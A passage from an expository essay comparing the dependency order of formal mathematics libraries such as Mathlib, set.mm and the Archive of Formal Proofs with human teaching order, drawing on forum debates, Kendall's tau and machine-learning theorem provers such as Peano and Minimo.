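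Developers can change the hierarchy to make Lean faster. Mathlib used to have a single definition for commutative monoids with an order that respects the multiplication. Whenever Lean had to check that something was a commutative monoid, it also searched through all the ordered structures. Yuyang Zhao replaced the single definition with a combination of three: a commutative monoid, an order, and a statement that the order respects the multiplication. This gave every theorem about ordered monoids new dependencies, although nobody had discovered anything new about ordered monoids. According to Baanen and colleagues, the change cut the time Lean spends on finding instances by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster.

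### The Archive of Formal Proofs: the order of arrival

Contributors to Mathlib can move one another's theorems around because they all work on one library, whereas authors in the Archive of Formal Proofs work on separate entries. The archive's page template gives every entry a title, an author and a submission date, and has a space for the entries it depends on. An author who wants to use another entry imports one of its theories by name, as in the help page's example "ABC.Some_ABC_Theory", where ABC is the entry and Some_ABC_Theory is the theory.

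The order in which entries were submitted to the Archive has little to do with their subjects. dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists the Archive as a journal with yearly volumes. Its list in *Archive of Formal Proofs, Volume 2015* begins with the verification of a numerical procedure called the UpDown scheme, followed by finite automata in set theory and a method for factoring matrices. Authors have to wait for someone else's entry only if they build on it. Isabelle checks imports but not dates, so an author who revises an old entry could make it depend on a newer one.

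Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, studied how often authors built on one another's work. They drew an arrow between two entries if any theory in one imported a theory in the other. In April 2015 the Archive contained 215 entries and 64,497 lemmas, but the graph had only 97 arrows and a depth of 6. Almost half of the entries, 106, had no link to any other, so they could appear anywhere in a list of the Archive without breaking a dependency.

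They also compared the Archive with citations between scientific papers. In several fields of computer science, 80 to 90% of papers belong to one network in which one can get from any paper to any other by following citations in either direction. The largest such network in the Archive had 70 entries, about a third of the total, and the second largest had five. Nine other entries built on the most popular one, a framework for handling sets and similar collections of data.

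Although Archive entries have few links to one another, many start from Isabelle's own library, which contains the standard theory of sets, lists, integers and real numbers. Blanchette and colleagues found that authors imported the most popular optional parts of that library about twice as often as the most popular entries in the Archive. The shared foundations therefore have a dependency order, but people added much of the work that builds on them in whatever order they finished it.

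The Archive of Formal Proofs grew from 14 entries to 215 in eleven years without a plan for which branch of mathematics should come next. What people finished depended on their research interests. Of the 215 entries, 146 were in computer science and 82 in mathematics or logic, with some in both. The five most productive authors had written a third of the code, all of it on programming languages, data structures and the automatic checking of systems.

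These figures are now out of date. Baanen and colleagues report that the Archive grew from about a million lines of code in 2015 to 4.8 million by August 2025, and that about half of its articles analyse or verify particular algorithms. Huch's *Structure in Theorem Proving* (2022) reported preliminary signs that the Archive's dependency graph is "scale-free", meaning that a few items are used by very many others while most are used by hardly any. The many items that are rarely used put few constraints on the order of the rest.

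The dates don't matter for checking proofs, because the session files and import lines contain the dependencies. *FVEL* (2024) describes how to extract them from the Isabelle proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel. A program first reads the name, parent and directories of every session, then goes through the theories in each session and connects them by their imports. Huch and Wenzel (2024) analysed the graph of theories in the Archive to check many of them at once, and Li and colleagues cite their work for a speed-up of more than 100 times. That speed-up is possible only if large parts of the Archive don't depend on each other.

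### set.mm: from logic to 2 + 2 = 4

Set.mm starts with much more basic material than a mathematics course does. Metamath's home page for the database lists its axioms in the order propositional calculus, predicate calculus, set theory and the Tarski–Grothendieck axiom. Propositional calculus deals with whole statements and words such as "not" and "if … then". Predicate calculus adds "for all" and "there exists". The axioms of set theory specify which sets exist, and the last axiom provides extremely large sets that some parts of modern mathematics use.

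Numbers first appear in set.mm as sets. In set theory 0 is the empty set, 1 is the set that contains only 0, 2 is the set that contains 0 and 1, and so on. These sets are the finite ordinals, and set.mm defines addition for them and proves a version of 2 + 2 = 4. It then builds the positive fractions, the positive real numbers, all the real numbers and finally the complex numbers, each of which is a pair of real numbers. The symbols "2" and "4" that the rest of the file uses stand for complex numbers, so set.mm defines them only after this construction.

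The database thus has two proofs of 2 + 2 = 4. Metamath's *Theorem 2p2e4* numbers the ordinary version 12,536 and the ordinal version 8,606, so nearly 4,000 statements separate two theorems that most people would regard as the same. The maintainers chose one kind of number for most purposes, so that a theorem about complex numbers also applies to 2 without conversion. Using the ordinals throughout would have allowed simple arithmetic to appear earlier.

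The proof is short. Metamath's *Theorem 2p2e4*, in a sister database that uses a stricter form of logic, shows the steps. By definition, 2 = 1 + 1, 3 = 2 + 1 and 4 = 3 + 1. Therefore 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) and 4 = (2 + 1) + 1. The right-hand sides are equal because addition is associative. To use associativity, the proof must also show that 1 and 2 are complex numbers, and it takes the fact that 1 is complex from the axiom ax-1cn.

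The maintainers of set.mm prove about two dozen basic properties of the complex numbers from set theory, then state each one again as an axiom. Later proofs use only these axioms, so they don't depend on accidental features of the construction, such as the fact that a complex number is a pair. Someone could replace the construction with another that has the same properties, and the later proofs would still work. The axioms also make it easy to see which properties of numbers a theorem needs. Most of the number axioms used in the set.mm proof of the Pythagorean theorem come from this list.

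The restated axioms also change the dependency graph. An axiom has no premises, so the arrows from 2 + 2 = 4 stop at these axioms without reaching the construction of the complex numbers. The software would accept a file that put the theorems about complex numbers before the construction or left the construction out. The construction comes first because the maintainers want to prove every property before they assume it.

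Anarcocap-socdem (2024) noted in *Trying to understand 2p2e4* that Metamath's site gives the longest path from 2 + 2 = 4 back to an axiom as 184 layers. But when Anarcocap-socdem traced the proof with the Metamath program, the maximum path length was 84. An earlier message, *Is there a proof for "2+2=4" without passing through the reals?* (Anarcocap-socdem, 2021), quoted the site's count of the steps.

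| Count | Longest path | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath's site | 184 | 26,323 |
| Trace by the Metamath program | 84 | 12,178 |

The figures probably differ because the program stops at the restated axioms, while the site's figures continue through the construction of the complex numbers to the axioms of set theory. Both step counts include each theorem's proof once, however often other proofs cite it. The program's trace involves 619 theorems. It would grow to about 5.9 trillion steps if it repeated a theorem's full proof every time another proof used it.

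By the site's count, 2 + 2 = 4 in set.mm has a longer chain behind it than any theorem in Mathlib, whose declaration graph has a depth of 84. (The program's figure for 2 + 2 = 4 is also 84, by coincidence.) Yet the sum is hardly deeper mathematics than the theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. In Metamath, even small steps of logic are separate theorems with their own place in the file, whereas in Lean much of the logic is part of the language, and Lean can confirm 2 + 2 = 4 for natural numbers by calculating both sides. Depth therefore partly measures how finely the people who built a system chose to divide its proofs.

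## Does library order match the order in which people learn mathematics?

Children learn that 2 + 2 = 4 many years before they see the axioms of set theory, so the beginning of set.mm nearly reverses the school order. Later parts are closer to the order in which students learn. In Metamath's *Theorem List*, the table of contents of set.mm, arithmetic comes before prime numbers, limits before infinite sums, and matrices before determinants. Students meet these topics in the same order, which is hard to avoid because, for example, defining a prime number requires multiplication. Galois theory uses groups to study the solutions of equations, so both libraries and university courses have to cover groups first.

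Set.mm's contributors divide mathematics into the same subjects as universities do, with parts called "Elementary Number Theory", "Basic Linear Algebra" and "Basic Topology", but the order of those subjects is often odd. Inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist, come just before the real numbers (statements 10,697 and 10,859). Categories come before groups. Elementary geometry is Part 16, after an exotic number system called the surreal numbers, although most people learn some geometry at primary school.

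### An argument on the Lean forum

In *output the dependencies between theorems as a directed graph*, Inoue (2023) asked on the Lean community's forum whether Lean could graph the dependencies between theorems. Inoue was drawing such graphs by hand for a roadmap of what learners should study and in which order, and expected an automatic version to have "considerable educational significance".

Trebor Huang answered that the logical order need not be the teaching order. Huang's example was that people learn about real numbers before Cauchy sequences.

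Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has taught Lean to undergraduates, objected more strongly. He thought there was ample evidence that deductive order is a poor way to learn mathematics. He argued that students who began by proving that the integers form an ordered ring and the rationals an ordered field would never reach the real numbers, because the proofs are so tedious. On his first day at university, his lecturers told him that the real numbers exist and have no gaps, and that he needn't worry about why.

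Buzzard also noted that Mathlib covers measure theory (the general theory of length, area and volume) and topological vector spaces (vector spaces with a notion of nearness) before calculus in several variables, and calculus in one variable after that. He added that first-year students learn about finite groups without seeing a definition of "finite", whereas Mathlib has thousands of lines about finite sets and about multisets, in which an item can occur more than once.

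Inoue agreed that Mathlib's graph would not be educational, but suggested writing a textbook in Lean and drawing its graph instead. Buzzard's examples don't count against this idea, because a textbook author could choose definitions to suit learners. But Lean would then only display a teaching order that the author had chosen.

Buzzard cited no studies to support his view, and he and Huang chose their own examples, but those examples can be compared with the libraries.

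### Checking the examples

Huang is right that Mathlib introduces Cauchy sequences before the real numbers, while people learn about the real numbers first. Mathlib uses this order because it constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences of rationals. The set.mm library instead constructs them from Dedekind cuts, starting at statement 10,859, and reaches limits of sequences later, at statement 15,452. The mismatch therefore comes from Mathlib's choice of construction, and a formal library can avoid it.

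Buzzard's claim about one and several variables also holds. According to the introduction to Mathlib's file on one-dimensional derivatives, its basic notions are based on the corresponding ones for Fréchet derivatives. Topological vector spaces come earlier still, because the Fréchet derivative is defined for functions between them, according to Loogle, a search engine for Mathlib.

His claim about measure theory is more doubtful. The type that Loogle displays for the derivative includes a field with a norm, vector spaces and topologies, but no measure, and the concept of a derivative doesn't require one. Measure theory could still come first in the import graph, because a file may import another for a single lemma. Contributors have also moved many files since 2023. Searching the import graph that Li and colleagues published would settle the question for the February 2026 version.

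In set.mm, measure theory comes before derivatives. Lebesgue measure, the standard way to assign lengths to complicated sets of real numbers, begins at statement 25,378, and the section on derivatives follows the one on integrals. The maintainers could have defined derivatives first, since the definition doesn't need an integral.

The example of finite sets applies to set.mm as well as Mathlib. The set.mm section on finite sets starts at statement 9,172. A later section, starting at 10,292, compares eight definitions of "finite" that are not equivalent without the axiom of choice. Both sections come before the real numbers.

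The tedious work that Buzzard complained about is long. In June 2016, Wheeler counted 3,014 theorems behind the construction of the complex numbers in set.mm. But a reader could skip them all, much as Buzzard did on his first day at university, by starting at statement 11,186, where the maintainers restate the properties of the complex numbers as axioms.

### What counts as learning a topic

Whether a library matches the learning order depends on whether one looks at the first use of an idea or its first rigorous treatment. Children count finite sets, and teenagers calculate with real numbers, long before they see either defined. Both libraries introduce the real numbers far too late to match first use, but Mathlib's order is quite normal for a rigorous treatment, because a university lecturer who constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences also has to define those sequences first.

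*Concept dependency tracking*, a Learning Subwiki page about planning one's studies, distinguishes "hard" from "soft" prerequisites. School algebra is a hard prerequisite for calculus. The construction of the real numbers is a soft prerequisite for real analysis, because it makes understanding more solid but most students can do without it at first. In Lean, every prerequisite is hard, even if it would do little to help a beginner.

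Some subjects also appear in more than one course. HKN Illinois' *Course List* includes both "Linear Algebra with Computational Applications" (257) and "Abstract Linear Algebra" (416). A student may therefore meet some theorems twice, first for lists of numbers and then for vector spaces in general. Mathlib's contributors prefer to prove only the general version.

When Lean users write for learners, they choose a different order from Mathlib's. The Lean community's *Differential Calculus*, a chapter of an online textbook, begins with functions from the real numbers to the real numbers, as an introductory calculus class would. The general derivative follows in the second section, and measure theory comes in the next chapter. Readers import a finished library, so they can use a theorem long before they learn what its proof depends on. The chapter covers only one subject, but it teaches Mathlib's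 own theorems in nearly the opposite order, which is better evidence against a match than forum opinions are.

### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

Examples on either side can't show how well two orders agree overall. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, takes every pair of items into account. A pair is concordant if the same item comes first in both rankings, and discordant if different items do. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

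τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Suppose a course covers a, b, c in that order and a library has b, a, c. The two pairs that include c are in the same order in both, and the pair of a and b is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

The Lean community's *Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib* can serve as a substitute for a syllabus. It lists topics from the French curriculum, with pointers to where Mathlib covers them. The table shows six topics from its sections on analysis, in the list's order. The numbers for set.mm mark where the relevant section begins. A metric space, the fifth topic, is a set with a distance between any two of its points.

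| Topic | Place in the French list | Statement in set.mm | Place in set.mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 1 | 10,859 | 1 |
| Cauchy sequences and limits | 2 | 15,452 | 2 |
| Derivative in one variable | 3 | after 25,762 | 6 |
| Exponential, sine and cosine | 4 | 16,029 | 3 |
| Metric spaces | 5 | 24,197 | 4 |
| Lebesgue measure | 6 | 25,378 | 5 |

Six topics form 15 pairs. Only the three pairs that match the derivative with a topic after it in the French list are discordant, so Kendall's τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

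Mathlib has no single order, so only some of the pairs have a ranking. Cauchy sequences come before the real numbers, which come before the other four topics because the definition of each involves real numbers. Metric spaces come before the derivative because Mathlib defines derivatives over a field with a norm, and a norm provides distances. This gives ten ranked pairs, eight concordant and two discordant, so τ is again 0.6. (Statisticians call this version, which leaves out unranked pairs, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma.) The definitions may not rank the other five pairs, but imports could, and the result could then be anywhere between 0.07 and 0.69, depending on how they rank them.

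These figures illustrate the measure but aren't evidence about the libraries, because the result depends heavily on which topics are chosen. For set.mm, τ is 0.6 with these six topics, but it would be 1 without the derivative. Adding Euclidean geometry to the original six would lower it to 0.14, since geometry comes before analysis in the French list and after it in set.mm. A topic's position is also debatable. Set.mm has a more general treatment of Cauchy sequences from statement 25,167, and using that position would reduce τ from 0.6 to 0.33. The French list also groups topics by subject rather than by when they are taught, and students may well study two of its sections in the same term.

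Nor is 0 the right standard of comparison. All the other topics need the real numbers in set.mm, so five of the 15 pairs would be concordant whatever the maintainers did. If they had arranged the other five topics at random, half of the remaining ten pairs would agree with the list on average, and the mean of τ would be 5/15, or 0.33. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 29 would score at least 0.6. Someone who paid no attention to teaching would therefore have about one chance in four of matching the French list as well as set.mm does. (This ignores any dependencies among the five topics, which would change the odds.)

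### The order of discovery

Learning order also differs from the order of discovery. Newton and Leibniz worked with derivatives in the seventeenth century. A precise definition of limits followed in the nineteenth, Dedekind published his cuts in 1872, and Lebesgue introduced his measure around 1900. Calculus students meet these topics in roughly the historical order, but the libraries reverse much of it. Algebra teaching is closer to deductive order than to historical order. Galois used groups to study equations around 1830, before anyone had defined them abstractly, but algebra courses now start with the abstract definition.

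Hans Freudenthal, a Dutch mathematician who became an influential writer on teaching, used the term "antididactical inversion" for the way mathematical writing reverses the order of discovery. Authors put the key definitions first, although the person who found the result usually settled them last. Freudenthal compared this to a preface, which readers see first but the author writes last.

Freudenthal thought teachers should present mathematics as its discoverers could have found it if they had known what we know now, and as students would find it with guidance. He didn't want teachers to repeat all of history's detours. Gravemeijer and Terwel (2000) relate his idea, called guided reinvention, to the work of the Belgian educator Ovide Decroly, who wanted pupils to follow a topic's development through history with a teacher's help. Both are forms of the genetic principle, the view that teaching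 should follow the way a subject grew. Freudenthal's ideas became part of an approach that, according to Utrecht University's *Realistic Mathematics Education*, arose in reaction to formalistic and mechanical teaching.

By Freudenthal's standard, a formal library is an extreme case of inversion, because the proof assistant rejects any file in which a definition comes after its first use. Mathlib's contributors often take the inversion further when they generalize. For example, they put the Fréchet derivative, a twentieth-century refinement, before the older one-variable derivative. But the genetic principle is a recommendation, not evidence of which order teachers follow or whether students learn more from one order than from another.

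### The order of concepts in textbooks

Textbooks are better evidence of how people arrange mathematics for learners. Christianson, Blevins and Bassett (2019), in *Architecture and evolution of semantic networks in mathematics texts*, studied ten linear algebra textbooks. For each book, a program picked out the phrases most likely to be mathematical concepts, between 146 and 453 per book. It then read the book sentence by sentence and connected two concepts when they first appeared in the same sentence. The network this builds is meant to imitate how a reader's knowledge grows.

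In the finished networks, Christianson and colleagues distinguished a core of closely connected concepts, such as "matrix", "determinant" and "vector space", from a periphery of more specialized ones. Core concepts tended to appear earlier than peripheral ones in all ten books. But when they shuffled the sentences of each book, they found no consistent difference between the real and shuffled versions. A frequent phrase is likely to appear early in any order, so the early appearance of core concepts is weak evidence of a deliberate curriculum that puts foundations first.

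They also looked for holes in the network, which they call knowledge gaps. Suppose a book has connected "matrix" with "determinant", "determinant" with "eigenvalue", "eigenvalue" with "basis", and "basis" with "matrix". The four concepts form a ring with a hole in the middle. A later sentence that mentions both "matrix" and "eigenvalue" divides the ring into two triangles, which the method counts as filled, so the hole closes. A simpler kind of gap is two groups of concepts with no connection between them.

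Gaps between separate groups generally closed sooner in the real books than in the shuffled ones, so textbook authors seem to link new topics quickly to old ones. For rings and larger holes, the results varied from book to book. Christianson and colleagues also built an artificial version in which each new concept arrives with all its connections to earlier concepts. It had almost no gaps, whereas the real books had many. Textbook authors evidently leave some connections between concepts until after they have introduced both. A topological order can't represent this choice because it only specifies which item comes first.

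Readers on Goodreads, a book review website, tended to give lower ratings to books whose gaps lasted longer. The rank correlation was −0.86 for gaps between separate groups. This is weak evidence about learning because only seven of the books had at least five ratings, and the correlation was significant only when the program added connections one at a time rather than a whole sentence at once.

Christianson and colleagues studied books rather than formal libraries, and the connections in their networks have no direction, so the networks can't show which concept a reader needs first. Their use of shuffled books as a baseline can still be applied to library order. The differences they found among the ten books also suggest that linear algebra has no single learning order for a library to match.

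### A comparison that researchers could run

Nobody seems to have published a large measured comparison of a formal library with a syllabus, though much of the material for one exists. In *TheoremGraph*, Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) linked 11.7 million statements from mathematics papers with 388,105 declarations from 25 Lean projects, including Mathlib. A language model summarized every statement in plain English, and a second model turned each summary into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings had similar lists. For each Lean declaration, a program then looked for the most similar statement in the papers.

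GPT-5.4 classified 47,952 of the 100,799 closest pairs (48%) as the same result or a close variant. The share was 87% among the most similar pairs. Kurgan and colleagues also tested the search on projects whose authors had linked informal statements to Lean declarations by hand. The match that the author had linked ranked first in 43.5% of cases and in the top ten in 69.9%. In some of the apparent failures, the search had returned another valid statement of the same result.

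The main weakness for a study of learning order is that the informal statements come from research papers, which seldom state first-year theorems. Kurgan and colleagues acknowledge that well-known results can go unmatched for this reason. The informal dependency graph also can't be used to test whether authors put results in dependency order, because two of the three methods for finding its arrows accept only those that point backwards in document order.

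A better study would apply the same matching method to textbooks. *NaturalProofs*, a dataset described in *Connected Theorems* (2025), already includes theorems from one textbook on real analysis and one on number theory. More books from different countries would help, as would university timetables and online courses such as Khan Academy's. The researchers would need to decide in advance whether to record a concept's first use, its first rigorous treatment, or both.

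The French list would provide a second way of matching, because people chose its links to Mathlib by hand, but it would need correcting first. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Question about Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, noticed that the companion list of missing topics included the special linear group, which Mathlib already had. Kim Morrison, one of Mathlib's maintainers, replied that the list is often out of date. The comparison would also have to leave out topics that are really missing, so it would cover only the mathematics that somebody has chosen to formalize.

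The researchers could next calculate τ for every combination of library and textbook. They would need to compare each value with a baseline from random orders that respect the library's dependencies. A program can produce such an order by starting with the actual one, then repeatedly picking two neighbouring items at random and swapping them unless one uses the other. After enough repetitions, the result is close to a random choice among all valid orders. The researchers should also compare the textbooks with one another. If two analysis books agree with a τ of only 0.7, they shouldn't expect a library to match either book much more closely.

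Comparing the two libraries with textbooks would answer different questions. The only order between Mathlib's files comes from their imports, so a low τ would mean that its contributors had chosen definitions and proofs unlike those used in teaching. In set.mm, the informative pairs are those whose order the dependencies don't determine. If these pairs matched textbook order no more often than they would in random valid orders, there would be no evidence that the maintainers followed a syllabus when arranging the file. If they matched it about as often as two textbooks match each other, set.mm would have an implicit curriculum that resembles human teaching for reasons other than logic.

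## Can a machine find a human-like learning order without being given one?

A library might match the order of textbooks because its contributors learned from textbooks, or because some orders suit any learner, human or not. One way to separate these explanations is to let a machine learn some mathematics without being given the human order and see what order it arrives at. Poesia and Goodman (2022) tried this with school algebra in *Peano*.

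### Five algebra sections in random order

They used five sections of the algebra course on Khan Academy, an educational website.

| Section | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Substitution and evaluating expressions | a = 10 × (5 − 2) |
| 2. Combining like terms | a = (10 + x) − 5 |
| 3. One-step addition and subtraction equations | x + 5 = 8 |
| 4. One-step multiplication and division equations | x × 3 = 6 |
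| 5. Two-step equations | (x × 3) − 1 = 2 |

A program generated the problems by putting random numbers into 17 templates. It picked a section at random for each new problem, so the agent (the program that learned to solve them) never received Khan Academy's order.

Peano is the formal language that Poesia and Goodman designed for the experiment. Each step of a solution can only apply one axiom or function to objects already in the solution. Axioms include a + b = b + a and the rule that one may subtract the same number from both sides of an equation. The list of possible steps is therefore finite, whereas a prover in Lean always has infinitely many valid steps, because a single step can build an object of any size, such as the successor of the successor of the successor of 0. With a finite list, an agent can start by picking steps at random instead of imitating human proofs.

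The agent gave each possible step a probability, used these probabilities to search for solutions, and trained on the solutions it found. It learned to solve the first two sections, where solutions take up to six steps. It made almost no progress on the third section, equations, where solutions take up to nine steps. Choosing steps at random would produce the shortest solution of x + 1 = 2 about once in 10¹² attempts.

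### Turning repeated steps into tactics

Poesia and Goodman then let the agent build its own tactics from its past solutions. A program compared every pair of equally long sequences of steps. If both sequences applied the same axioms in the same order, it wrote a tactic that covered both, with a parameter wherever they differed. It scored each tactic t by

u(t) = m(t) × (|t| − 1) / p(t)

Here |t| is the number of steps in the tactic, m(t) is the number of places in past solutions where it fits, and p(t) is its number of parameters. A tactic replaces |t| steps with one, so the top of the fraction is the total steps saved. For example, one tactic applies the axiom a + 0 = a and then uses the result to simplify an expression. It has two steps and two parameters, so if it fitted 30 places, its score would be 30 × 1 / 2 = 15.

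The agent added high-scoring tactics to its list of possible steps and rewrote its old solutions with them, so later tactics could contain earlier ones. Once it had 18 tactics, it could solve a one-step equation in three moves by subtracting a number from both sides, simplifying the left side, and then simplifying the right. Random choices would find that solution about once in 780,000 attempts. The agent eventually learned to solve all five sections.

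### From tactics to an order

Let D(p) be the set of tactics that the agent's solution of problem p uses, directly or through other tactics. Poesia and Goodman put problem p before problem q whenever D(p) is a proper subset of D(q), meaning that the solution of q uses every tactic the solution of p uses and at least one more. If the solution of p uses only tactic A and the solution of q uses only tactic B, either problem can come first. The rule therefore gives a partial order with many topological orders, like the dependency graph of a library.

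They drew 100 of these topological orders at random, labeled each problem with its section number in Khan Academy's order, and compared each order with Khan Academy's by Kendall tau distance. This distance counts discordant pairs, in which a problem from a later section comes before one from an earlier section. For example, if four problems come from sections 1, 3, 2 and 2, in that order, the list has two discordant pairs, because the problem from section 3 comes before both problems from section 2. Five of the six pairs in this list contain problems from different sections, so a random order of the same problems would have 2.5 discordant pairs on average.

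Orders consistent with the agent's tactics were significantly closer to Khan Academy's than random orders were, judging by 99% confidence intervals. The intervals measure the variation among orders drawn from one agent's tactics. They don't measure how much the result would change if a retrained agent built different tactics.

The agent's order only partly matched Khan Academy's. The agent could solve x + 0 = 2 directly from the axioms, so that equation could come at the beginning, whereas Khan Academy's students reach equations in the third section. Poesia and Goodman point out that Khan Academy also has to explain the material, so it groups ideas that are easy to teach together. Their agent only attempted problems, so it didn't need such groups.

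### A second agent

Poesia and Goodman next cut one of the recovered orders into three blocks and trained a new agent on it. The agent saw only the first block until it solved 90% of the problems, then the first two until it reached 90% again, and finally all three. It built tactics as it trained.

The second agent learned faster than the first and mastered the two-step equations significantly earlier. Poesia and Goodman show the speed-up as learning curves but don't give a figure for its size. They compare it to the way students now learn calculus in a few months, although mathematicians took centuries to develop it. The comparison leaves out the first agent's work, which the second agent needed for its curriculum. Poesia and Goodman didn't train an agent on Khan Academy's own order, so the experiment can't show whether the recovered order was better or worse for a machine than the human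 one.

### Does a shared order come from the mathematics?

Every problem in the experiment can be solved from the axioms alone, so the problems could logically come in any order, and nobody gave the agent the human one. The agent's order agreed with the human order because reusing old solutions helped it. An agent with limited search time can solve two-step equations only after it has found shortcuts for simpler problems, and human students are in much the same position.

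This makes a match between a library's order and a syllabus weaker evidence of human influence. Comparing set.mm with random orders that respect its dependencies would control for the agreement those dependencies force. If some agreement remained, the maintainers might have followed a syllabus, but they might also have just put easy results before hard ones, which a machine with no knowledge of syllabuses could do too.

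But people shaped the experiment in other ways, even though they withheld the order. They chose the problems, and two of the five sections consist of practice in simplifying expressions, which the equations require. The agent received all the intermediate problems of a human course and only had to find their order. An agent that saw only two-step equations would probably have failed, since its random attempts would almost never have produced a first solution to learn from. Poesia and Goodman also decided what counts as a simplified expression, made arithmetic such as 5 − 2 = 3 a single step, and wrote the axioms in a form that applies only where people tend to use them.

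Their comparison with random orders is also an easy test to pass. Two-step equations contain one-step equations, so almost any measure of complexity would put the two-step equations last. Sorting the problems by solution length might have matched Khan Academy's order just as well. If so, the tactics would explain nothing that solution length doesn't. The agent saw thousands of problems, but they came from 17 templates in five sections, which is a small sample of human teaching.

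The result is also difficult to apply to formal libraries because the agent always met particular cases before the general method. It built a tactic only after finding at least two solutions that shared a pattern, whereas Mathlib's contributors often prove the general theorem first. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect similar orders from people and machines that learn by solving problems, but a weaker reason to expect that order in a library written for reuse.

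### Minimo: a machine that sets its own problems

An agent that invents its own problems avoids the objection about stepping stones. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent, called Minimo. It starts with only the axioms of a subject, written in the Peano language, and a small, randomly initialized language model. The model writes conjectures one character at a time, and a filter allows only characters that can still lead to a well-formed statement. The same model then guides a search for proofs.

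Minimo tries to propose conjectures that it can barely prove. After each round, it measures how likely its current model was to produce each proof it found. It labels the least likely 10% "hard" and the most likely 50% "trivial", then trains the model to write more of the hard kind. Most early proof attempts fail, but Minimo also learns from other statements it proves along the way. A search that starts from the false statement 2 + 1 = 0 may find a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which Minimo treats as a success. Without learning from these extra proofs, it ended up proposing only easy statements.

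Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three subjects. The proofs of Minimo's own conjectures became longer:

| Subject | Average steps, early to late | Longest proof, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |
| Groups | 2.67 to 5 | 4 to 9 |

This is an order from easy to hard, but it doesn't resemble a course. In group theory, Minimo began with statements such as e = e, where e is the identity element. By the last round, its longest proof was of the conjecture that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). A textbook author would have no reason to include it. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't store a theorem and use it later, so every proof starts from the axioms. The easiest way to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer. Its theorems also have no dependency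 graph, because none of them uses another.

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on theorems people had chosen. They used a list of propositional logic theorems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. Minimo didn't train on these theorems, but it proved more of them after each round. In the game, only the final version proved succ n + m = succ (n + m), called succ_add in the toy library. The main part of its proof took 12 steps, compared with seven in a proof written by a person. In the toy library, zero_add and succ_add have the same depth, so depth alone wouldn't predict that succ_add would be among the last theorems Minimo proved.

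The test measured how many theorems Minimo proved, not the order in which it proved them, but the paper's appendix allows a rough check of the order. It lists 30 of Kleene's statements (the main text says 35) in his order. Minimo proved four of them only in its last version, and these are numbers 5, 25, 26 and 28 in the list. Their average position is 21, compared with an expected 15.5 for four picked at random. Random picks would average 21 or more about one time in ten, so this is at most a hint that Minimo's order agrees with Kleene's. Kleene's order also isn't necessarily a teaching order, since he grouped many of the statements by the logical connective they are about.

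### Successors that build a library

Later researchers tried to give such agents a library that grows. UseFor, the system in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, adds a test of usefulness to Minimo's loop. A theorem counts as useful if later proofs reuse it and it makes them easier to find. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) note in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* that UseFor's developers also asked a language model whether the theorems looked useful. Language models learn from human writing, so this check also measures how closely the theorems match human taste.

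Ota and colleagues avoided human judgement while their system was learning. The system starts with three axioms of propositional logic and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". At first it combines these at random, keeps every theorem it happens to prove, and practises proving those theorems again. At the end of each generation, it discards special cases of more general theorems. It then adds the remaining theorems that it has most trouble proving again to its library, because having these ready saves the most work. Over six generations it discovered tens of thousands of theorems and added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 to the library, 38 in total.

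No person arranged the order of this library, though much of that order isn't fixed. Theorems from the same generation can't use one another as lemmas, so they can appear in any order within that generation. By the measure used earlier for Mathlib, at least 91 of the 149 bits needed to specify an ordering of 38 theorems are free.

Some of the contents look familiar. One theorem says that if A is false, then A implies anything, and logic textbooks contain it too. Others look strange, such as

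(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

This is one of the three axioms with an unnecessary assumption D inserted. A person would be unlikely to name it, but GPT-5 used it in a proof that it had failed to find without the library. The system's discoveries covered 30% of 30 problems based on Kleene's textbook. Like Minimo's tests, this measures which human theorems the system reached. Ota and colleagues don't compare the order in which it reached them with a human order.

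Someone could make that comparison with set.mm, which starts from essentially the same three axioms and the same rule. They could look up each of the 38 theorems there and calculate τ between its generation and its place in the file, leaving out any, like the strange one above, that set.mm doesn't contain. Propositional logic is a small subject, but neither the problems nor the stepping stones would come from a human course.

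Other recent work focuses on which theorems a machine should pursue. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) say that programs like Minimo, which write conjectures for a prover, tend to produce artificially complex theorems that aren't fundamental. They propose rewarding variety among the conjectures. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built Fermat, an environment in which a program can invent concepts as well as theorems, and used evolutionary algorithms to search for ways of scoring how interesting they are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) compares Minimo and Fermat with two programs that write code. It suggests that making conjectures and compressing past solutions are important, because all four do both in some form. Peano's score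 for tactics also measures compression. But people designed all of these systems, so the resemblance may partly reflect shared ideas among researchers. Nobody seems to have compared the order of any of these systems' discoveries with a syllabus.

### Machines that learn from human text

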